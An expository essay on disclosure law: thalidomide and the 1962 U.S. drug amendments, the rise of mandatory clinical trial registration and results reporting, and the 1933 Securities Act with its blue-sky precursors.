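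Kefauver introduced his bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the Kennedy administration did not support it at first. Morton Mintz, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, recalled in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media* that in early summer 1962 Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill at a meeting kept secret from the senator.

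By then the news from Germany was more than six months old. Taussig had described the deformities to a medical conference and to a House committee considering stronger drug laws. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press had published a few reports, but they had little effect. Most Americans still had not heard about the drug by that summer, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*

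Kefauver's staff then told the *Post* about Kelsey. Mintz's front-page article of 15 July 1962 presented her as a stubborn official who had prevented "an appalling American tragedy". Seventeen days later a Senate hearing revealed that Merrell had handed out 2.5 million tablets, and in August President Kennedy warned that some might still be in medicine cabinets. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Congress left out the drug-pricing proposals that had been Kefauver's original purpose.

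Thalidomide fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because the public and policy makers did not learn of it at the same time. Members of Congress had heard Taussig's evidence well before the *Post* published its story, and Kefauver's office chose when to give the story to the press. Thousands of children had been injured abroad, but Congress was moved by the story of an American official who had kept the drug off the market, followed by the news that thousands of Americans had taken it anyway.

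Peltzman, who disliked the requirement that drugs be proven effective, doubted that Congress would have passed it without thalidomide. Kefauver's proposals already contained the requirement, but the disaster brought the votes to pass it. The rules on testing have a more mixed origin. Swann notes that the 1961 bill already gave the FDA more control over drug trials, while the agency's 2012 history credits provisions that its own staff drafted after the disaster. The clause on patients' consent was clearly a response to thalidomide. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added it at the last minute, after asking whether people knew when they were taking experimental drugs. The FDA's survey of Merrell's doctors had found that many patients did not.

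### What changed on 10 October 1962

The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* replaced the waiting period with pre-market approval. The government had 180 days after a filing, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. If officials missed that deadline, the company still could not sell the drug.

A company also had to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug had the effects claimed on its label. The Act defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including tests on people, by qualified experts. In practice, Swann explains, this came to mean randomised double-blind trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and neither patients nor doctors know who received it until the end. The FDA also had to check whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked. Drugs on sale before 1938 remained exempt from approval, and the FDA was still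 trying to bring their makers into the system in 2006.

The new controls on testing moved disclosure earlier. Previously, a company could give an experimental drug to thousands of people before the FDA knew the drug existed. The Act allowed the government to demand the results of animal tests before any human trial, along with signed promises from doctors to supervise their patients and not pass the drug on to anyone else. Congress wrote that regulations "may" impose these conditions, so the duty to notify the FDA depended on regulations the government issued in 1963.

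FDA staff called the resulting file an IND, short for a notice of claimed investigational exemption for a new drug. It described the drug's chemistry, the animal tests, the planned trials and the doctors who would run them. The company had to update it at least once a year and report alarming side effects immediately. The company did not have to show as much as in a new drug application, but the FDA could order changes to a trial or stop it. Kelsey ran the branch that read these notices. The branch began with two or three hundred, and by the mid-1970s it received six to nine hundred a year.

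Congress required the government to issue regulations making doctors tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. But a doctor could skip this if he considered it "not feasible" or against the patient's interests, an exception that popular accounts of the law usually omit.

### Whether the remedy fitted the harm

Critics object that the new rules would not have caught thalidomide. The Cato Institute's article cites two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argued in 2007 that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent needed to reveal the defect. They added that a normal application covered too few patients to show a harm so rare among newborns. The article also points out that thalidomide worked well as a sedative. It was unsafe, but the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938.

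The critics are largely right about efficacy. The FDA's standard reply is that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, because even a small risk is not worth taking for a medicine that does nothing. That is a good reason to require proof of efficacy in general, but it does little to answer the critics here, because thalidomide worked as a sleeping pill. The requirement might still have narrowed the drug's use. Merrell had also recommended thalidomide for asthma, cancer, tuberculosis and poor schoolwork, and would have had to drop any of these claims that it could not support with a controlled trial.

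Their argument about testing is weaker because it assumes that the FDA had to discover the birth defects itself. Kelsey did not discover them. She kept the drug off the market by insisting that Merrell prove it safe, and evidence of harm arrived from abroad before the company had done so. The Cato Institute's article attributes this to luck, and notes that a regulator can always avoid approving a dangerous drug by delaying long enough for foreigners to find the problems. This is partly true. If Merrell had submitted competent studies in the autumn of 1960, Kelsey might have had no lawful reason to refuse, and American women could have been taking thalidomide for a year before Lenz gave his warning.

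West Germany shows how much harm that year might have caused. Grünenthal sold the drug there for about four years. It was made prescription-only because of the nerve damage, but it stayed on sale until Lenz's warning, and WETA puts the number of German babies with severe defects at more than 2,500. Distillers was also selling thalidomide in Britain when the British journal published the letter that alerted Kelsey. European companies added a warning about neuritis to the label and kept selling the drug, while the same side effect gave Kelsey grounds to keep it off the American market. The 1938 rule had therefore already protected most Americans from the drug, which counts against the claim that thalidomide proved the rule was too weak.

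The old law failed to control the free distribution of thalidomide, which led to about ten of the 17 American births of children harmed by the drug. The 1962 remedy does address this failure. An investigational notice would probably not have stopped Merrell from starting trials, because the animal tests were reassuring. But the FDA would have known who had the tablets when the news came from Germany, instead of obtaining the names five months later, in late April. Some women were presumably in early pregnancy, when the drug did its damage, during those months.

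Within a few years, despite the rule, companies had again distributed an experimental drug, the solvent DMSO (dimethyl sulfoxide), widely and without adequate control. Kelsey recalls that the FDA again learned only afterwards who had received it. She also found that some investigators kept poor records or falsified them, and in 1967 the agency set up a separate unit to inspect their work.

### Peltzman and the missing drugs

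Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the amendments' downsides. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

A fall after a law does not prove that the law caused it, so Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments. In his model, companies want to have a certain number of formulas available, *N\**, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between that number and the formulas that already exist:

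*n* = *k*(*N\** − *N*)

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *N* is the number of formulas at the start of that year, and *k* is the share of the gap between desired and existing formulas that companies close during the year. Peltzman estimated *k* at about 0.67 from 1948 to 1962 data, so if companies wanted 60 more formulas than existed, they would introduce about 40 that year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

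Peltzman then weighed the benefit patients lost from good drugs that never appeared against the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. He estimated that the losses were much larger, and that the amendments harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their drug spending. He reached the same conclusion when he used experts' ratings of the drugs instead of sales figures.

The FDA and others answered that the industry had used up its easiest discoveries. Peltzman's own figures lend this some support, since the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. In his model, market conditions explain that earlier fall, but the model rests on only fifteen years of data. For the years after 1962, it adjusts for changes in prescriptions and in spending on doctors, and Peltzman attributed all of the remaining shortfall to the law. But thalidomide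 itself may have made companies and doctors more cautious, and the FDA might have become stricter under its old powers.

Peltzman's best reply is a comparison with Britain. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. A worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, so something particular to the United States probably explains part of the decline. He thought the comparison understated the effect of the American rules, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and would abandon some drugs if those rules made them too expensive to develop. But two years is a short baseline, and Britain had its own drug controls for at least part of the later period. Kelsey noted that other countries adopted rules similar to the American ones.

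The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, though it is hard to believe it was zero. The Cato Institute's article suggests that patients may have about 60% fewer good new drugs today, which goes beyond the evidence because Peltzman's data end in 1970. His estimate of a 5 to 10% tax is also incomplete because it excludes the amendments' effects on safety. It counts the useful drugs that patients lost but not any injuries that the new controls on trials prevented.

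## Hidden trial results and the duty to register clinical trials

Under the 1962 law, a drug company had to give the FDA results from well-controlled trials before it could sell a new drug, but did not have to show them to anyone else. Doctors learned about drugs largely from medical journals, and companies chose which trials to write up for the journals. The FDA could therefore know that half of a drug's trials had failed while the doctors prescribing it had read only about the successful ones.

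Turner, Matthews and colleagues explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) why the FDA's files are more reliable than the journals. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application, and must specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. When it applies, it must report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. This stops a company from omitting a failed trial or switching to a more favourable measure after seeing the results.

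The FDA's reviews of approved drugs were public but hard to get. Outsiders could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency later put newer ones on its website. Kirsch and colleagues (2008), in *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, asked for everything the FDA could release on the trials of six antidepressants and received photocopies. For nine trials in which the drug had not done significantly better than a placebo, the copies left out patients' average improvement. Few practising doctors would have gone to this trouble. Drugs the FDA had never approved usually had no public review.

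### A registry for patients

The proposal for a public registry of trials long predates the scandals that made registration compulsory. In *Publication Bias: The Case for an International Registry of Clinical Trials* (1986), the cancer researcher John Simes examined the evidence on treatments for advanced ovarian cancer. In the published trials, patients who received a combination of drugs lived significantly longer than patients who received one. The difference was no longer significant when Simes pooled the trials listed in a cancer registry, both published and unpublished. He argued that researchers should register every trial before they know its result, because a trial registered at the start stays in the registry whatever the outcome.

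Congress ordered a registry to help patients find trials they could join, not to expose hidden results. A 1988 law had set up an information service for people with AIDS who wanted to join trials of experimental drugs. Section 113 of the FDA Modernization Act of 1997 required a registry covering all serious or life-threatening diseases, and the National Institutes of Health opened the website ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000. Companies had to give the purpose of each trial, who could take part, where it was running and whom to contact, but they did not have to report results. The Act set no penalty for failing to register a trial, and many companies did not register theirs.

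The 1997 registry is an example of mandatory disclosure without a prior drug disaster. AIDS was a catastrophe, but patients were demanding access to new medicines, not protection from them. The example is weak, however, because the registry did nothing about hidden results and nobody enforced the requirement to register.

### Paroxetine and Vioxx

GlaxoSmithKline sold the antidepressant paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug to any patient, and many prescribed it to children. On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued the company for fraud. According to the complaint, GlaxoSmithKline had run at least five trials in children and adolescents and published only one of them, concealing evidence that the drug did not work in this group and might increase suicidal behaviour. An internal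 document from 1998 had advised staff to manage the release of the data to limit commercial damage. The company denied wrongdoing. In August it settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public website.

GlaxoSmithKline had submitted these trials to the FDA in 2002, when it sought approval for paroxetine's use in children. In June 2003, a year before Spitzer sued, British and American regulators warned doctors against giving the drug to under-18s. Spitzer's case was new because it treated the failure to publish the trials as a fraud on the public, even though the FDA had them.

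Publishing the results would not have been enough to make the danger obvious. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, a 2011 article, describes how suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts in antidepressant trials went unreported because companies recorded them under labels such as "emotional lability" or counted the patients as drop-outs. To recognize the danger from a summary table, a reader would have needed to know what those labels covered.

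Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) on 30 September 2004 after testing whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients who took the drug for more than 18 months had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, a figure Merck disputed.

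If that estimate is roughly right, Vioxx was a catastrophe in the strict sense, but it is a poor example of hidden results. An earlier trial, VIGOR, had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller, naproxen. A leading journal published VIGOR in 2000, and the FDA discussed it at a public meeting in February 2001. Doctors therefore had the most important evidence, but many misread it because they accepted Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart.

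Evidence of concealment came later. In December 2005 the journal's editors complained that the VIGOR article had left out three heart attacks. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, using documents from lawsuits, reported that Merck's own analyses in 2001 had found more deaths among Alzheimer's patients taking the drug, and that the company did not give those analyses to the FDA until 2003.

### The editors' rule

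Medical editors acted before any legislature did. In September 2004, three weeks before Merck withdrew Vioxx, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would no longer publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it in a free public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. Members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*.

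The rule worked because a company that wanted the option of publishing a good result in a famous journal had to register the trial before it knew the result. If the trial failed, the company could still keep quiet, but anyone could see that the trial had taken place and ask what happened. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, a rise of 73%. The 1997 Act had achieved much less, even though it was legally binding.

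The editors could not make anyone post results, and they had no power over a company that did not care about publication. Members of Congress introduced the Fair Access to Clinical Trials Act, which would have required both registration and results, in October 2004 and again in 2005, but it did not pass either time. In 2007 Congress had to renew the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews. Supporters added the trial requirements to the renewal bill because it was almost certain to become law.

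In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski reported that GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) appeared to raise the risk of heart attack. They had found unpublished trials of the drug on the website the company set up under its settlement with New York. President George W. Bush signed the FDA Amendments Act on 27 September.

The scandals explain this law better than thalidomide explains the 1962 efficacy rule. Researchers had asked for a registry since 1986, but the bill that became section 801 appeared only after the paroxetine suit and the withdrawal of Vioxx. The paroxetine case also supports the law's requirements better than the Vioxx case does. If the 2007 rule had been in force in the late 1990s, GlaxoSmithKline would have had to post the results of its failed trials in children within about three years of finishing them, before many of the children who took the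 drug were given it. For Vioxx, a posted table of results would have added little to the VIGOR article.

### What companies must disclose, and when

The present duty comes from section 801 of the 2007 Act and the government's 2016 "final rule" implementing it, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). They cover most trials with some connection to the United States that test FDA-regulated drugs, biological products or medical devices. They exclude Phase 1 trials, which are small early tests mainly of safety and dosage, and small feasibility studies of devices.

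The company or researcher responsible for a trial sends the information to the National Library of Medicine, which checks it and publishes it on ClinicalTrials.gov. Registration includes the trial's design, the treatments, who can take part, and the outcomes that the researchers will measure. The results must include:

- how many patients started and finished in each group, with their ages, sexes and other basic characteristics
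- the results for every primary and secondary outcome chosen in advance, with the statistical tests
- all deaths and serious adverse events, and other adverse events that affected more than 5% of any group
- the trial's protocol and its plan for statistical analysis

The library publishes totals for each group, not the records of individual patients.

Suppose an invented company, Corran, enrols the first patient in a trial of a new drug on 1 March 2024. It has 21 days, until 22 March, to register the trial. On 30 June 2025 it takes the last measurement needed for the primary outcome, so its results are due on 30 June 2026. If the FDA has not yet approved the drug but Corran still hopes for approval, it can file a certificate by that date and delay submitting them for up to two more years. If the FDA approves the drug on 1 February 2027, Corran has thirty days, until 3 March, to submit its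 results.

Corran's drug could therefore be on sale for a month or more before the public sees the results. Under the 1962 system, the FDA receives them before sale, but the public has no guarantee of seeing them by then. The company may also have been treating patients for three weeks before it registers the trial. The editors' rule is stricter about when registration must happen.

### Drugs that never reached the market

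The 2007 Act originally required results only for products the FDA had approved. If Corran had finished its trial in 2010 and then abandoned the drug, it would never have had to post the results. Congress could not agree whether to include unapproved products and left the question to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had three years to settle it but took nine.

Companies had a reason to keep failed trials secret, since the results can show competitors what a company is working on. But volunteers take the same risks whether or not the drug reaches the market, and other researchers may repeat a dangerous mistake. In 1980 British doctors tested the heart drug lorcainide in a trial of about 95 people who had had heart attacks. Nine patients on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. The doctors thought this was probably chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial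 reasons, and nobody published the trial until 1993. By then doctors had widely prescribed similar drugs to heart patients, and a large American trial had shown in 1989 that two of them increased deaths.

The 2016 rule extended the duty to unapproved products, but only for trials that reached their primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017. In 2020 a federal court in New York ruled that companies must also post results of older trials if the FDA approved the product after the trial ended. Older trials of drugs that the FDA never approved remain exempt, as do Phase 1 trials, the stage at which many drugs are abandoned. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that in July 2025 the FDA also released more than 200 of its own letters refusing applications, often with passages blacked out to protect intellectual property.

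### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The best measurement of the gap between the trial results in the FDA's files and those in the journals appeared in January 2008, four months after Congress acted. Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They searched for a published article on each trial, wrote to the manufacturer if they found none, and compared the FDA's verdict on each trial with the one in the article. The FDA had classed a trial as positive if the drug beat the placebo on the outcome chosen in advance. The researchers called a trial "questionable" if the drug did not beat the placebo on that outcome but did well on several secondary ones, or if the trial failed for other reasons.

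| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

According to the 51 published articles, 48 of the trials (94%) were positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. In the eleven articles that contradicted the FDA, the researchers presented a different, favourable result as the main one, and nine of those articles omitted the original main outcome.

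The study also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit, using the effect size, *g*. This is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' results vary. Across all the drugs, *g* was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published benefit was 32% too large. If patients' scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average improvement over placebo would be 3.3 points according to the journals and 2.5 according to the FDA's data. The FDA's data still showed that the drugs worked better than a placebo.

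Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them. Journals do prefer striking results, but rejection does not easily explain the eleven misleading articles, because someone had to write them that way. The problem also extended beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found examples in the treatment of 40 medical conditions.

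Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration in *g* had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The improvement is encouraging but rests on only 15 negative trials. The drug vilazodone accounts for much of the remaining bias. Its makers published its two positive trials and none of its five negative ones. The 2022 article lists registry numbers for both published trials but for none of the five unpublished ones, presumably because those took place before the editors' rule. Registration may well have helped, although journals and companies were also under much closer scrutiny by then.

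### Compliance and the missing fines

The legal requirement to report results took full effect only in January 2018, a year after the 2016 rule came into force. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford University published the first thorough check of compliance in *The Lancet* in 2020. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied considerably more often than universities and hospitals.

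Compliance seems to have improved since then, but estimates differ. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law had no results on the website. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trials, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5% in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*. It blames the discrepancy on bad drafting, which forces officials to look deep into each trial's file to decide whether the law covers it. The lower figure would be a clear improvement on the 36% missing in 2020. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science in Oxford runs a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publish a running count.

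The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day until it submits its trial results, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The agency first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, then impose fines if the offender has not corrected the violation within 30 days. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the column for fine amounts was empty in the list of formal notices in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*. The FDA also sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex that October, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*.

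On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent automated emails to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to check whether they owed results. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED and had suggested the approach, expects the emails to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind a petition for fines, worried that they might be "more symbolic than substantive". The FDA had already rejected that petition. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency cited its discretion over enforcement but agreed to make its pre-notices public.

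People also disagree about why results go missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad news. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write about FDA rules, think most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and companies that no longer exist. The poor record of universities in 2020 supports them, since a university usually has no share price to protect. A count of missing results can't show which explanation is right, because a company hiding a failed drug and a professor who has lost interest look the same on the website, but fines would give both a reason to report.

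The FDA has more leverage over a company that wants its approval. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* notes that companies must certify that they have met the trial-reporting rules when they submit certain marketing applications. A company that has abandoned a drug has no application to file for it, so the 2016 rule is hardest to enforce for the unapproved products it was meant to bring under the reporting requirements.

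## The 1929 crash and the Securities Act of 1933

### The crash and the losses on new securities

On 28 and 29 October 1929 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell by 23%. Prices recovered part of the loss that winter and then fell for two years. The index reached its low in July 1932, 89% below its September 1929 peak.

Most of that loss fell on people who had bought existing shares from other investors. The Securities Act of 1933 deals mainly with the sale of new securities to the public, and nobody knows exactly how much buyers lost on those. The Department of Commerce's *A Study of the Economic and Legal Aspects of the Proposed Federal Securities Act* (1933), which Congress printed with its hearings on the bill, counted $50 billion of new stocks and bonds between 1919 and 1931. An expert from the department shocked members of the House by calling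 half of them "undesirable or worthless", according to Time's *National Affairs*.

That proportion is somewhat doubtful. In its written study, the department claimed only that a considerable portion had little or no value, and it acknowledged that good statistics on questionable securities are hard to collect. In the spring of 1933, with the economy near its lowest point, bonds from an honest company ruined by the Depression could look as worthless as fraudulent ones. The study's two specific examples, more than $800 million spent on foreign bonds and about $100 million of mortgage bonds on property in Washington, together make up about 2% of the total.

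### From the crash to the Act

President Roosevelt signed the Securities Act on 27 May 1933, 43 months after the crash. By comparison, the 1938 drug law came about nine months after the first sulfanilamide deaths.

Congress turned to disclosure only after its members had proposed other measures. Eight of the bills that the Department of Commerce lists from the Congress that sat until March 1933 dealt with short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) or with bucket shops (sham brokerages). Legislators could not tell from the fall in prices what had caused it, and many began by blaming the people who had bet on it.

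Meanwhile the Depression deepened. President Hoover accepted a federal agency to lend money to banks but strongly opposed further programmes. By the winter of 1932–33 several governors had declared "bank holidays" to stop depositors withdrawing their money, according to *New Deal Economic Policies FDR and the Congress 1933 1938* (2021). Roosevelt beat Hoover in November 1932. The Democratic platform, written that June, had promised to make sellers of stocks and bonds file true information with the government, including their bonuses and commissions.

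The Senate banking committee opened an investigation of the stock exchange in April 1932, with short sellers as its main target. The investigation became famous after Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, took over as the committee's chief lawyer in January 1933. In February he questioned Charles Mitchell, chairman of the National City Bank. The bank's securities company had sold $90 million of Peruvian bonds in 1927 and 1928 without telling buyers that its own staff had repeatedly described Peru as a bad risk. Peru defaulted in 1931. Mitchell resigned within days of testifying.

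The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* credits the momentum of Pecora's hearings with helping the Act through Congress. James Landis, who helped to draft the Act, described the hearings on the bill itself as "wholly devoid of any sensationalism" in a May 1934 article, *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, and wrote that nobody there opposed the President's aims. He was defending the Act against bankers, so he had a reason to make its passage sound sober. But the Democrats had committed to disclosure seven months before Pecora was hired, so he cannot have prompted that commitment. The election probably did more than either the crash or the hearings to determine when the law passed. Roosevelt signed it twelve weeks after he took office, and fifteen other major laws date from the same hundred days.

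### Why Congress dropped Thompson's bill

Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the FTC, wrote the administration's first bill. It required sellers to register new securities with the FTC, and it allowed the FTC to revoke a registration for fraud, insolvency, dishonest advertising or "unsound business principles". The last ground would have required officials to judge whether a business was sound.

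Giving the FTC the power to strike out unsound companies conflicted with the message Roosevelt sent to Congress with the bill. He wrote that the government should take no action that anyone might construe as approving or guaranteeing a security. If the FTC struck out some companies as unsound, investors would naturally assume that it considered the rest sound.

*The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (Platt, 2024) describes Thompson's bill as an attempt to give the government broad power to plan the economy by choosing which companies could raise money. The Department of Commerce study that accompanied the bill makes it look less radical. According to the study, the bill did not try to prevent speculative investment, because many American industries had begun as speculations. The bill relied mainly on signed statements, publicity and liability for falsehoods, as the final Act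 did. The power to revoke registration for unsoundness was therefore a large exception within a disclosure bill.

Members of Congress thought the bill too strict in some places and too lenient in others, according to the SEC Historical Society. Sam Rayburn, who was steering it through the House, asked Roosevelt's adviser Raymond Moley for an alternative, and Moley called Felix Frankfurter, a law professor at Harvard. Frankfurter sent Landis, a younger colleague, and Benjamin Cohen, a lawyer. They wrote a new bill in April with Thomas Corcoran, who already worked for the government. The Senate passed a version of Thompson's bill, but the final law followed the new House bill, which gave officials no power to judge whether a business was sound.

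### The registration statement and liability for errors

A company's registration statement had to describe its business, its capital, how it would use the money it raised, and what it was paying its directors and underwriters (the firms that bring an issue to market). It also had to include a recent balance sheet and three years of profits and losses, certified by an independent accountant. Buyers received the main facts in a prospectus. Under the original Act, a company could not offer its securities during the twenty-day waiting period after filing. Congress first allowed offers during that period in 1954.

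The government did not vouch for the registration statement, so the Act gave private people a reason to make it accurate. Section 11 let buyers sue if the statement misstated a material fact or was misleading because of an omission. They could sue the company, its directors and chief officers, the underwriters, and experts such as accountants. Everyone except the company could avoid liability by proving that he had taken reasonable care. The care required depended on the person. Landis expected more checking from the main underwriter than from a small one, and thought a director had little excuse for not knowing how many shares he himself owned.

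Landis illustrated damages under the Act with a bond first offered at $100. One investor buys it at $75 and another at $125, and both later sell at $60. If the registration statement was materially false, the first recovers $15. The second lost $65 but recovers only $40, because the Act did not count anything paid above the offering price.

His other example caused more alarm. Suppose a careless error made a $90 bond look worth $100, and the price then fell to $30 for unrelated reasons. An investor who bought at $100 and sold at $30 could recover the full $70, although the error accounted for only $10. Landis defended this partly as ordinary law, since a buyer of misdescribed goods could already return them for the full price even if the market had fallen. He also wanted to frighten people, because ordinary damages and the threat of prosecution had not stopped bankers from hiding important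 facts in the 1920s. Under such a rule, a single error in a 1928 prospectus could have made its signatories liable for investors' losses in the crash. Congress changed the rule in June 1934 so that defendants no longer had to pay for any part of a loss that they could prove had another cause.

### How officials stretched the twenty days

The duty to register took effect in July 1933, and companies immediately filed registration statements, with accounts of the number ranging from 24 to more than 100. The FTC had about a dozen people to read them. According to Platt, they found every statement materially deficient and recommended formal proceedings against all the companies. Baldwin Bane, who ran the FTC's new securities division, sent letters instead. Each listed the faults in a statement and invited the company to correct them, with an implied threat of proceedings if it refused.

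The Act did not provide for such letters, and twenty days was too little time for the staff to write one and the company to act on it. Bane therefore told companies to file a "delaying amendment", a trivial change that restarted the clock. Once his staff were satisfied, they let the statement take effect early, although Congress had considered giving the agency the power to shorten the wait and decided against it. The SEC took over the Act in September 1934. Landis, who had worked with Bane and later chaired the SEC, eventually called the letters an "extra-legal development". Congress approved early effectiveness in 1940.

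The SEC's comment letters almost replaced its formal powers. More than 96% of the registration statements that took effect between 1946 and 1951 had received one. Between 1955 and 1971 companies filed 32,312 statements. The SEC issued stop orders against 66, and companies withdrew 546 after receiving its comments. In practice, companies waited until the staff had no more objections, because although they could in theory ignore a letter and let the twenty days pass, they risked a stop order and lawsuits.

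The Act's waiting period thus came to work much like an approval system, at least for the quality of the disclosure. Platt argues that it also led people to believe, occasionally correctly, that officials were judging the investments as well. FDA reviewers later stretched the sixty-day waiting period in the 1938 drug law in much the same way when they reviewed thalidomide.

Changes in 2025 slightly loosened the disclosure duty. Since 2012 some companies have been able to submit their first registration statement confidentially. SEC staff later opened this option to all companies, and in March 2025 they extended it to new offerings by companies that had been public for more than a year. Those companies need to publish the statement only two business days before it takes effect, which leaves outsiders little time to find mistakes. In September the SEC announced that it would no longer hold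 up a company for requiring investors to take their claims to private arbitration. This could weaken the threat of lawsuits, because small investors can seldom afford to bring a claim alone. During the government shutdown that October, when most of the staff who review filings were on leave, the SEC reminded companies that they could omit the delaying amendment and let their statements take effect automatically after twenty days, as Congress had provided in 1933. A few companies went public that way.

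### Disclosure before the crash

Starting in 1911, Kansas required companies to obtain a licence from its bank commissioner before selling securities. Other states passed their own statutes in the following years, and these became known as "blue-sky laws", after salesmen who would supposedly sell people anything, including the sky. By 1931, 47 of the 48 states had such a law (Mahoney 2003, *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*). Most of these laws were stricter than the federal Act in that they required permission to sell. In 1923–24 Ohio granted permits for securities worth $95 million and refused them for $898 million.

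The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* attributes these laws to "real and spurious complaints" about travelling salesmen. No single disaster accounts for them. The Kansas law did follow the Panic of 1907, before and during which share prices in New York fell by almost half. But the Kansas legislature was worried about men selling doubtful mining shares to farmers, which had little to do with New York share prices.

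Mahoney tested several explanations for what made a state without a law more likely to adopt one. A strong progressive lobby made adoption much more likely, but the type of law depended more on how many small banks the state had, because those banks competed with securities salesmen for people's savings. Stricter laws also raised small banks' profits. These findings suggest that fraud alone does not explain why states chose to license securities instead of only punishing fraud. They do not prove that the complaints were invented, since bankers could sincerely object to swindlers who were also taking their deposits.

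In the draft paper *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*, Mahoney and Mei (2025) find that manufacturing capital grew more slowly under blue-sky licensing laws, although they acknowledge earlier studies that found benefits for companies with publicly traded shares. If licensing did slow that growth, the drafters of the 1933 Act had a good reason to leave out Thompson's test of soundness.

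Promoters could also avoid a state's law by selling from another state. Legally, a sale happens where the seller accepts the buyer's offer, so a promoter in New York could mail circulars to Illinois stating that no sale took effect until his own office accepted it, and Illinois law did not apply. State officials therefore began asking for a federal law long before the crash. During the First World War, millions of Americans had bought Liberty bonds, many of them as their first investment, and swindlers were persuading them to exchange the bonds for worthless shares. In August 1919, President Wilson asked Congress to act.

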